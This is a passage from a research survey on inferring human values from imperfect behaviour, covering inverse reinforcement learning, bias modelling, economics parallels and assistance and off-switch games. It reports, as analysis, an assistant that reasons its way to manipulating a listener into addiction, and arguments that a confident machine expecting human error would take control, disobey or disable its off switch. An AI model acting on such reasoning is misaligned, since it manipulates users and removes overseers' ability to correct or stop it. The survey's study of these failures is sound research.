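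### Does learning always need assumptions?

One response is that this problem arises throughout science, not only in learning human values. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories, including the theory that the sun will stop rising tomorrow. Scientists still learn from observations by making assumptions and checking the predictions that follow.

In ordinary science, new observations can rule out a theory, as tomorrow's sunrise would rule out the theory that the sun will not rise. A poor starting assumption therefore usually matters less as data accumulate. But every compatible pair predicts exactly what the person will do, so no observation of the person's behaviour can favour one pair over another. The learner therefore keeps whatever preference among pairs it started with.

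The response is right, though, that needing assumptions does not make a task impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say their result "is no reason for despair". They hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function will let a learner infer the rest from enough data, and some experiments have since recovered rewards that way. In an earlier essay on the same argument, Armstrong was more pessimistic, concluding that without the assumption of rationality "it seems IRL must fail".

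### How people read one another

People seem to tell values from mistakes by watching behaviour, which the proof rules out. Without first being shown a theory of human error, a passenger can usually tell whether a driver missed an exit or chose the scenic route, and a second passenger will usually agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. If people watching the same behaviour reach similar conclusions about what someone wants, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. The paper calls these normative assumptions. They include beliefs about which values a person is likely to have, such as disliking car crashes, and about what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

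This explains how passengers manage, but people's agreement doesn't show that their shared assumptions are correct. People also agree more about some cases than others. Those who agree about missed exits may disagree about whether a fast driver is reckless or just in a hurry. Armstrong and Mindermann can therefore, without contradiction, use agreement as evidence that normative assumptions exist and disagreement as evidence that a sensible decomposition is complex. An engineer could probably start by writing down the assumptions behind the judgements people agree on, but a learner would also need the assumptions behind the disputed ones.

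One possible normative assumption concerns how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only four tens could beat it, but her opponent is playing very confidently. She calls the bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the four tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call.

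An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell the two versions apart, provided the observer knew which quantity in her head stood for her chance of winning. One version estimates that chance from the cards and the other from her opponent's manner. The steps themselves do not show what the quantity stands for, so the observer would have to assume it, and this is hard to establish for a human brain.

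### When a machine can change the person

The same ambiguity makes it hard to distinguish helping someone from manipulating them. Armstrong's essay describes a simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a different button. The switch may have forced the agent to act against its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. It may have freed the agent to do what it wanted all along, or it may have changed what the agent enjoys. All three readings fit the agent's complete program, which Armstrong supplies.

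An assistant uncertain between such readings can have a reason to manipulate people. Suppose a music app can leave a listener alone, which is worth 5 to them, or get them hooked on one cheap song. Judged by the listener's original tastes, being hooked is worth 4. If the new craving counts as a genuine preference, it is worth 200, because it is so easy to satisfy. Even if the app gives that reading a probability of only 1%, it calculates

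0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 4 = 5.96

and gets the listener hooked. Armstrong and Mindermann make the general version of this argument. They add that a machine serving an irrational person has a further reason to take over, since it could pursue the person's goals better than the person does.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a version of the same difficulty. When people act without knowing what will happen, their choices depend on both their preferences and their expectations, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choice.

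His example is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. But suppose a selfish proposer has $10 to divide and believes that an offer of c dollars, up to 5, has a c/(10 − c) chance of acceptance. The proposer's expected gain is

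(10 − c) × c/(10 − c) = c

so it pays to raise the offer all the way to $5, where acceptance is certain. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two kinds of preference with three kinds of expectation. Four of the six offer exactly half, including both selfish and fair-minded types.

Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds that implausible as a general rule, because people trying to learn those probabilities face the same problems of limited data as economists do. In an earlier analysis of education, he found that if researchers wrongly assume young people consider their own ability when estimating what schooling will earn them, the researchers may conclude that young people don't care about those earnings. The stop-sign learner makes the same kind of mistake when it infers that the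 driver hardly minds a crash. Manski proposes asking people what they expect.

The economic models have a close counterpart to the degenerate pair in which the driver intends everything. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always fit the data by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. The stop-sign driver rolls through 71% of the time, so rolling gets a reward of ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34 and stopping gets ln 0.29 ≈ −1.24. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula turns this gap of 0.9 back into a 71% chance of rolling. The rewards fit the data perfectly, but they only restate how often the driver takes each action.

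If we know either a person's values or their mistakes, their behaviour can reveal the other. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers used the direction of serves to estimate what players believed about their chances, and attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs. In most of life, the reward is harder to specify.

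### When the person is fully rational

Assuming perfect rationality would not remove every gap between choices and well-being. Kőszegi and Rabin give a deliberately extreme example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death might still be happiest if death were the only option, because their well-being depends on which options they have as well as on what they pick. No choice could reveal this. If offered a choice between having both options and having only death, they would keep both, because they want someone else to impose death. We can rule out the example only by common sense, which is an assumption rather than something observed in the person's choices.

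A more realistic case is a person who always gives money when asked. They may enjoy giving, or they may give to avoid guilt and wish nobody had asked.

Assuming that an agent is rational also leaves gaps in predicting what it will do. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner has the complete policy, which already specifies how the person will act in every situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who has seen an AI system act in only some environments. They assume that the system makes the best choice according to its own model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environments where it was trained.

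In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose outcome also depends on blood pressure. The observer wants to know what the AI will do for patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have learned, which agree on everything seen in training. For these new patients, one model predicts success rates of 80% for the first treatment and 20% for the second, while the other predicts 40% and 80%, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

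If the new condition was common during training, past behaviour may rule out some decisions. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something has changed, not how, cannot rule out any decision. They also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a goal other than the measured one. Without an assumption about how the two goals are related, the AI's behaviour in training gives no information about its choices in a new environment. If they assume that a good result on the measured goal is also good by the AI's own goal at least 90% of the time, the range of possibilities in the medical example narrows, but not enough to exclude either treatment.

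### How far one assumption can go

Kőszegi and Rabin also give an example in which a modest assumption is enough to identify both a mistake and a preference. A woman who has just seen a coin come up heads three times can take a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She takes the second, although with a fair coin it is worth $102.50 on average and the first is worth $105. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she has seen no flips she takes the bet with the higher average payoff.

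If a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, her choices show that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads. If she also maximises her expected winnings, she must think the chance of tails is above 35/65, or about 54%.

The researchers can then use this mistake to interpret a choice where her preferences are less obvious. After three heads, she prefers a gamble paying four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one paying five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she thinks is more likely, so she must like oranges more than apples. An observer who assumed she knew the true odds would miss this and might wonder why she chose less fruit.

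Someone could still insist that she makes no mistake and just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that this fits her choices equally well. They prefer the gambler's fallacy because it gives general guidance in advance, whereas the alternative needs another odd taste for each new pattern of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't contradict this, because Kőszegi and Rabin add an assumption about money that most people would accept.

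How much a researcher can infer about people's preferences from their choices depends on the researcher's assumptions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that vary with seemingly arbitrary features of how the options are presented. They can identify preferences exactly under stronger assumptions, but only partly under weaker ones.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the whole practice of treating departures from rational choice as mistakes and then reconstructing the preferences supposedly behind them. This assumes that consistent preferences exist beneath the behaviour. The gambler probably does have a settled taste in fruit, but someone whose choice of pension changes with the layout of the form may have no settled preference to recover. In that case,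 any preference the learner reports comes from its own assumptions.

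## The case that the error shrinks when human mistakes are modelled

The impossibility proof shows that a learner needs some assumption about the mistakes people make. Psychologists have spent decades describing these mistakes, so suitable assumptions may already exist. On the optimistic view, a learner will get closer to what people value as its model of them includes more of their real mistakes.

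### Why Alice waits

In the procrastination experiment by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice does her task on the last of nine days. The work carries a penalty of 1, finishing brings a reward R that the learner has to estimate, and each day of delay reduces the reward slightly. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour plus noise therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that R is less than 1, which is why it misjudged her.

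The learner that avoided this mistake also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a model of impatience in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its face value. A larger k means a stronger preference for earlier rewards. The learner estimated R, k and the amount of random noise together.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives a standard example of this impatience. A person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1, tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to the person today, so they take the $100. From a month away, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110, but on day 30 they take the $100 instead.

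The same formula makes Alice put off her task. Suppose that k is 1, that R is 2.5 and arrives the day after she does the work, and that the penalty for lateness is too small to matter. On any morning before the last, she compares two plans:

Work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

She decides to work tomorrow, and the next morning she makes the same calculation. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and 0.25 is better than nothing, so she works.

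With k = 1, Alice behaves this way for any R between 2 and 3. If R were lower, she would never do the task, and if it were higher, she would start at once. A perfectly rational Alice would work on the first day whenever R was above 1, so the learner could infer only that R exceeds 1. But the learner must know k to narrow R down this way. With k = 2, the same nine days imply an R between 3 and 5, and nothing in the record favours one range over the other.

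Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that when people discount hyperbolically, IRL generally cannot infer enough about the reward function from their behaviour to identify the best policy. Allowing for Alice's bias kept the learner from a confident mistake, but the learner still could not infer exactly how much the task matters to her.

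### Temptation, or a shop that was closed

Evans and colleagues also allowed for false beliefs. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. One prefers a vegetarian café and takes the shortest route to it, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

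The longer route has other possible explanations. If the noodle shop on that route is closed, the person may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs and impatience. When Evans and colleagues asked volunteers to explain the same walks in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three to which the learner gave the highest probabilities.

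In a harder case, a person ate donuts on two occasions and took the long way round to the café on another. A learner with no model of temptation inferred a preference for donuts because the person chose them more often. The full learner gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. Of 50 volunteers who saw the same record, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. The two figures agree within that margin, but both are close to 50%.

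Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations. They say that finding another standard and using more realistic settings are priorities.

### Learning the biases instead of listing them

These learners can only find biases that someone has built into them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes what could happen when the person's actual bias is missing. A student expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month early, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an assistant built on it might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

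Shah and colleagues tried to learn the person's planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Training can adjust the network, the rewards, or both at once to fit the person's behaviour.

If the network can represent any planner, the impossibility proof applies. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They accept that this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also not enough, because it doesn't exclude the reversed planner. They tried two ways of filling the gap:

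- **A near-optimal person.** They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.
- **Some known rewards.** They trained the network on 7,000 tasks in which the learner was told what the person wanted, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

Shah and colleagues simulated people moving around 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Five of these people had a bias. Two were hyperbolic discounters, one who foresaw temptation and one who didn't, a third planned only a few steps ahead, and the other two were overconfident and underconfident about where their moves would take them. A sixth person had no bias, and a version of each of the six who also made random slips brought the total to 12. To score each method, Shah and colleagues had a perfect planner pursue the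 inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it collected.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of the largest possible reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| The person is near-optimal, with biases to be learned | 86.4% |
| Some rewards are known, with biases to be learned | 89.5% |
| Neither, with biases to be learned | 2.6% |

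Learning the biases gained 7 to 10 percentage points over the Boltzmann assumption. Without either extra assumption, the method recovered almost nothing, and a variant that alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards scored −3.9%.

When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the mazes, the version that scored 2.6% was nevertheless the best at predicting what all 12 simulated people would do. It predicted 72.4% of the unbiased person's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. The network had probably encoded people's behaviour in the planner and left the rewards almost meaningless, like the degenerate pair whose planner ignores the reward function. Anyone who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one that learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

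The neural network also planned inaccurately. For the unbiased person, the two successful methods scored 88.5% and 86.9%, whereas an exact planning algorithm that assumed near-optimal behaviour scored 98.1%. The exact algorithm even scored above 96% for four of the five biased people when they made no random slips. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the network's inaccuracy far exceeds the benefit of learning biases.

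This seems too pessimistic given the paper's own figures. Averaged over all 12 people, the exact algorithm scored only 71.9%, because it did very badly with most of those who also made random slips. It may have coped with the other biases only because a biased person in these mazes often reached the best square in the end, and a planner that knows where that square is can go there and stay. A bias that led people to the wrong square would be harder to ignore.

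### When a known mistake reveals more than good behaviour

A driver who never errs can reveal little about their values. Suppose rolling through the quiet junction saves the driver time worth 1 unit but carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of a crash. A perfect driver will stop if avoiding a crash is worth more than 2,000 units to them. Watching this driver stop 1,000 times shows only that the value is above 2,000.

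The driver who underestimates the risk fifty-fold rolls through 71% of the time. A learner that knows about this error, and about the randomness in the driver's choices, can use the risk the driver believes in, which is 1 in 100,000:

1 − C/100,000 = 0.9, which gives C = 10,000

This is the right answer, where the learner that assumed accurate beliefs got 200.

*Human irrationality* proves that an imperfect person can be far more informative about their reward function than a perfect one. In one construction, a rational person takes the same action under every possible reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person takes it with a different frequency under each, so enough observations identify the reward function exactly. In simulations on small random problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality (all but a distorted sense of gains and losses)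 were more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulator. A car had to merge into a lane between two slower ones, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner typically still gave the true weight a probability of about 25%, its starting value. With a driver who planned only three steps ahead, that rose to about 50%. The short-sighted driver revealed more by driving dangerously, leaving the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough.

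In these tests the learner was given an exact model of the person's bias. When it used the Boltzmann model instead, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. But in many cases, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still worked much better than the Boltzmann model, and so did a model that replaced one kind of short-sightedness with another.

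The stop-sign example shows how a rough correction can be enough. Each row below uses the same 71% record but assumes a different size for the driver's error.

| Assumed underestimate of the risk | Inferred crash cost | Perfect planner at the quiet junction | Perfect planner at the blind junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Rolls through | Rolls through |
| Five-fold | 1,000 | Rolls through | Stops |
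| Twenty-fold | 4,000 | Stops | Stops |
| Fifty-fold (true) | 10,000 | Stops | Stops |

The learner chooses the right action at both junctions if it assumes that the driver's underestimate is more than ten-fold. This is the strongest argument for the optimistic position, because the learner can be wrong about how bad a crash is by a factor of two or three and still drive correctly, as long as it knows which way the driver errs.

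A learner that already knew the rewards might estimate the size of a bias from behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* tests this for biases in what drivers notice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. The penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the trip. After 125 trips by each driver, the method measured a tendency to ignore cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The simulated drivers weigh such habits against the value of noticing an object, and parked cars matter so much that drivers usually notice them anyway. This makes the potentially more harmful bias harder to detect from ordinary trips.

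### How people read goals from mistaken actions

People constantly work out what others were trying to do, even when the attempt goes wrong. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model of how people do this. The model allows for three kinds of mistake: briefly confusing the goal with a similar one, planning too few steps ahead, and carrying out an unintended action.

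In the first experiment, 18 participants watched a character move through a maze towards one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one sequence, the character used a key on the first of two doors protecting the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised that the character wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the plan would fail. The model that allows for planning mistakes inferred the same goal. A Boltzmann model instead increased the probability it gave to the yellow gem, because that was the only gem still within reach and the model assumes that the character has thought everything through.

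In the second experiment, 27 participants watched a character spell one of five words with lettered blocks. When the character stacked "paer", participants concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The Boltzmann model gave more weight to words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from that stack.

Across all the sequences, the full model's judgements correlated with the participants' at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, better than any alternative. Its advantage came mostly from the larger mistakes. The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model on simple slips in the maze, and it also did well on planning mistakes that took only a move or two to undo.

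These results support the suggestion that people share assumptions about error, and give a first description of some of those assumptions. Participants couldn't always describe the assumptions they were using, though. In the block experiment, 70% noticed when a mistake had occurred, but they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. An engineer who asked people how they recognise mistakes might therefore get a poor answer. The participants also had an easier problem than a learner of human values would, because they chose from three gems or five words, and the right answer was always among them.

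### Combining several imperfect drivers

A company with recordings of thousands of drivers could try to learn from the differences between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses such differences without describing how anyone makes mistakes. It needs only an upper limit on how much each person loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the reward functions that put every person's loss within their limit.

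Suppose there are three routes across town, and the learner knows that one is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. One driver alternates between routes A and B, and another between A and C. The learner also knows that neither driver loses more than 0.5 per trip on average.

| If the good route is | Loss of the driver using A and B | Loss of the driver using A and C | Feasible for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
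| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | No |

Either driver alone leaves two possibilities. Together they leave only A, although both of them choose badly half the time.

In general, for each person k with limit ε_k, a feasible reward function r must satisfy

[value of the best policy under r] − [value of person k's policy under r] ≤ ε_k

Each such condition removes reward functions or leaves the set unchanged, so adding a person can never make the feasible set larger. Kim and colleagues prove that the set gets smaller if the new person's limit is below a threshold. This threshold is the share of time the person spends on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already covered. If that share is 10% and earlier recordings cover 500 combinations, the limit has to be below 0.0002. The threshold is so small partly because they scale the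 rewards to add up to 1 across all combinations. The set may still shrink with a larger limit, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

They also prove two recovery guarantees, both of which assume that the limits are never tight enough to exclude a correct reward function. The error is the most that the truly best policy could appear to lose under any reward function left in the set.

One guarantee applies when some weighted average of the people's behaviour comes close to the best policy. The error is then at most the remaining distance between the two, plus the same weighted average of the people's limits. The other guarantee applies even if nobody is close to optimal. The error is at most δ if, for each reward function that is wrong by more than δ, the recordings include somebody whose behaviour rules it out. That person's limit must be accurate to within δ under some correct reward function,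 and the best policy must outperform them by more under the wrong reward function than under the correct one. The wrong reward function then puts the person over their limit, so the learner discards it.

Even when the error is zero, the set still contains some useless reward functions. One that values every action equally, for example, satisfies every limit because no choice loses anything. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the feasible reward function under which the recorded people most outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy.

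One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, which are shortcuts for anyone who knows about them. Each simulated person knew about only one portal. With one person's data, the truly best policy appeared to lose 0.389 under the inferred rewards. With data from 20 people, the loss fell to 0.043. Maximum entropy IRL, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi drivers, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. It tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of these people usually missed the portals.

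In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use one of five tools correctly. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected by chance.

This depends on where the limits come from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while monitoring performance on a validation test. But a validation test needs a measure of good performance, which is hard to get when the aim is to find out what people value.

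The stop-sign driver loses 2.84 per junction, but we can calculate that only because we know that the penalty for a crash is 10,000. A researcher who believed the penalty was 200 would calculate a loss of 0.26. Limiting the driver's assumed loss to 0.26 would exclude the true penalty. A limit of 2.84 keeps the true penalty, but it also allows every other penalty from 0 to 10,000. The limits partly serve as a human model, and whoever sets them is making a normative assumption.

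Recording more drivers helps if they make different mistakes. In the portal test, whenever one person missed a shortcut, someone else knew it. But if every recorded driver underestimates the danger of a junction in the same way and rolls through it equally often, data from a thousand drivers is consistent with the same range of crash costs as data from one.

### Watching someone who is still learning

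Some mistakes disappear with experience, and a learner can use that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues put bounds on the error of an observer who sees a person's choices but not the rewards the person receives.

If the person's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, the observer can copy what the person did last time in each situation. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is then at most the person's total loss plus the number of situations. For example, if a person loses 100 over 10,000 decisions in 50 situations, the observer loses at most 150, or 0.015 per decision.

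The sizes of the rewards stay hidden because different reward functions can predict identical behaviour forever, and then no method can tell them apart. For example, someone who always takes the same action gets the most reward possible if that action is worth 1 and the others 0, but also if all the actions are worth the same.

Recovering the rewards requires the stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that their estimates converge on the truth. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and converts those frequencies into rewards, as in the amber-light example. The person's early mistakes distort the count, but they make up a smaller share of it over time. If the person's total estimation error grows no faster than the square root of the number of decisions, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than that square root, so the average error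 per decision shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee is weakest for rare actions, because the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. The driver in the amber-light example drove through 27% of the time. For an action that a driver takes once in 1,000 decisions, the bound is 270 times larger, and the observer would need roughly 73,000 times as many decisions to reach the same bound. The actual error could be much smaller, but the result doesn't guarantee that.

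Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results mathematically, without testing them on human data. They also point out that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture the limits of human thinking, since following it perfectly requires knowing exactly what each action is worth. Their guarantees suit someone discovering which films they like, but don't cover a bias that persists despite experience, such as that of a procrastinator who still puts things off after 40 years.

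### From simulated people to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from simulated people whose biases the researchers chose. *Human irrationality* explains that researchers use simulations because real people have many biases at once, some still undiscovered, and an experimenter can't assign a volunteer just one. The experimenter also can't check the result directly against a volunteer's true reward function, because they would have to infer that function from what the volunteer does or says. That inference requires an assumption about the volunteer's biases, which is what the experiment is supposed to test.

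Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace random noise with a limit on how much a person thinks before acting, and estimate that limit together with the person's goal. They tested this model on real behaviour by inferring destinations from routes, inferring speakers' meaning from their words, and predicting the next move in human chess games. It matched or beat Boltzmann models on all three tasks, and the limits it estimated for chess players were related to the players' skill.

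The chess result is good evidence that a realistic model of limited thinking describes real mistakes better than random noise does. But neither it nor the Lunar Lander result shows that a learner could recover values that nobody knew in advance, because the players' basic goal was already known in both cases. The chess test measured how well the model predicted players' moves, and the Lunar Lander test showed that modelling players' false beliefs about gravity helped them land.

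Driving research has made more progress towards realistic settings than towards testing real drivers. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses road scenes from recordings published by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers whose attention it estimates are still simulated. A test on a real person like Alice would need an independent measure of how much the task matters to her, and none of these methods provides one.

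## The case for using evidence other than behaviour

On the third position, behaviour is only one source of evidence, and a machine can also use what people say, how they correct it and what they have written. IRL therefore does not have to solve the problem of human error by itself. For example, a colleague who wanted to know how much Alice cares about her tedious task could ask her. She might say that it matters a great deal and that she always leaves things late, which nobody could establish by watching her for nine days.

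The impossibility proof still applies here because it covers everything Alice would say, so a learner still has to assume something about how her words relate to her values. But an assumption such as "people are usually right about their priorities when they have thought about them" may be easier to get roughly right than a model of every mistake people make.

### One reward function, two players

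*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes learning as a game between a person and a robot, of a kind researchers call an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The robot assigns a probability to each possible reward function and updates those probabilities as it sees what the person does.

A robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted their reward function as its own would try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it makes coffee for the person instead. The person also knows the robot is learning, so they have a reason to teach it.

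In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

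In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth exactly as much as 51 of each item:

92(1 − θ) = 51

When a person is teaching a robot, an action that looks like a small mistake can be a deliberate signal. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach the robot led to lower regret than demonstrations by an expert who ignored the robot. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate level of rationality. A robot that assumed random behaviour learned nothing, and one that assumed perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best route.

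The game assumes that people know their own reward function, but they often don't. Someone who has never eaten durian can't say whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that chooses on behalf of a person who is still learning what they like. In a later review of that work, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Lawrence Chan says the most important result is that a robot that ignores the person's learning can do badly however long the game lasts. This can happen because the robot may keep the person from trying the options they need to learn about.

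### When asking beats acting on the best guess

Take the quiet junction again, where the risk of a crash is 1 in 2,000. Suppose a car has learned from its owner's driving and gives a 90% probability to a crash cost of 200 and 10% to a cost of 10,000. Rolling is worth 0.9 in the first case and −4 in the second, so on average it is worth

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.41

A car acting on its best guess rolls through. Now suppose it can ask the owner whether to roll, and the owner always answers correctly. It then rolls only when rolling is worth 0.9, and stops otherwise:

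0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81

Asking gains 0.40, so it is worthwhile if the interruption costs the owner less than that.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result for a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. If the person is rational, letting them decide is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

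The owner can make some mistakes. If they give the wrong answer at random with probability e and the car obeys, the average value is 0.81 − 1.21e, which is higher than 0.41 as long as e is less than about a third.

Systematic mistakes are different because they can lead people with different values to give the same answer. An owner who believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 will say "go" whether a crash costs them 200 or 10,000, so the car can't learn from the answer which cost is right. Worse, a car that assumes the owner knows the real risk will take the answer as proof that the cost is 200 and have no reason to ask again.

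The car should instead have asked, "How much time would you give up to avoid a crash?" The owner can answer that without knowing the risk, and the car can look up accident statistics for itself. Driving reveals only the combined effect of how likely the owner thinks a crash is and how bad they think it would be, whereas the car can ask about either one separately. People may find it hard to put a figure on a crash, but at this junction the car only needs to know whether the figure is above 2,000.

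A machine can also have good reasons not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a badly designed machine may treat adults the same way. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained that a machine which grows confident about what someone wants, and expects them to make mistakes, will calculate that it should take control from them. If it starts by wrongly assuming that people care about only a few things, it will become too confident and disobey more often than it should. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want.

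Hadfield-Menell's example of the opposite failure was Clippy, the animated paperclip in Microsoft Word that kept offering to help with letters. People hated it even though it always went away when told to.

### An assistant that reads, surveys and checks in

Rohin Shah, who led the 2019 experiment on learning biases from simulated behaviour, was "fairly confident" by 2020 that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it would not work. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Shah still expected inferring preferences to be useful as one task for an assistant that is unsure what its user wants.

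Shah described how such an assistant might design a city, one of the tasks at which Christiano thought IRL would probably fail. It would read books about urban design, study what earlier planners did, survey the future residents and show its plans to the person who asked for them. If that person objected, it would explain its reasons and change the plan. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that watching people do the task might supply a fifth of the evidence, but Shah had imagined "much less than one fifth".

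They also discussed someone who eats cake, which might lead a naive learner to conclude that the person doesn't care about living long. Filan objected that the learner would also see them put on a seat belt. Shah answered that a learner assuming people act optimally could explain both by concluding that the person minds dying in a violent accident but not dying from the effects of eating cake. The learner can always add another odd preference, so watching a wider range of behaviour may not expose the mistake, though asking the person might.

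### Values as the outcome of deliberation

Christiano proposes defining a person's values by the outcome of a process of deliberation, instead of searching for a hidden reward function. Predictions of what the person would do guide this process. In one version, the person gets more and more information about the consequences of their actions and more time to think, and the machine extrapolates to the conclusion they would reach with no limit on either.

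If told only that the risk is 1 in 2,000, the stop-sign driver would see that rolling through is worth −4 and would nearly always stop. The machine does not need to model the driver's false belief, because the information removes it. This approach also makes better use of accurate prediction, because the machine could predict what the driver would decide after learning the facts, and that decision could be better than anything the driver has done.

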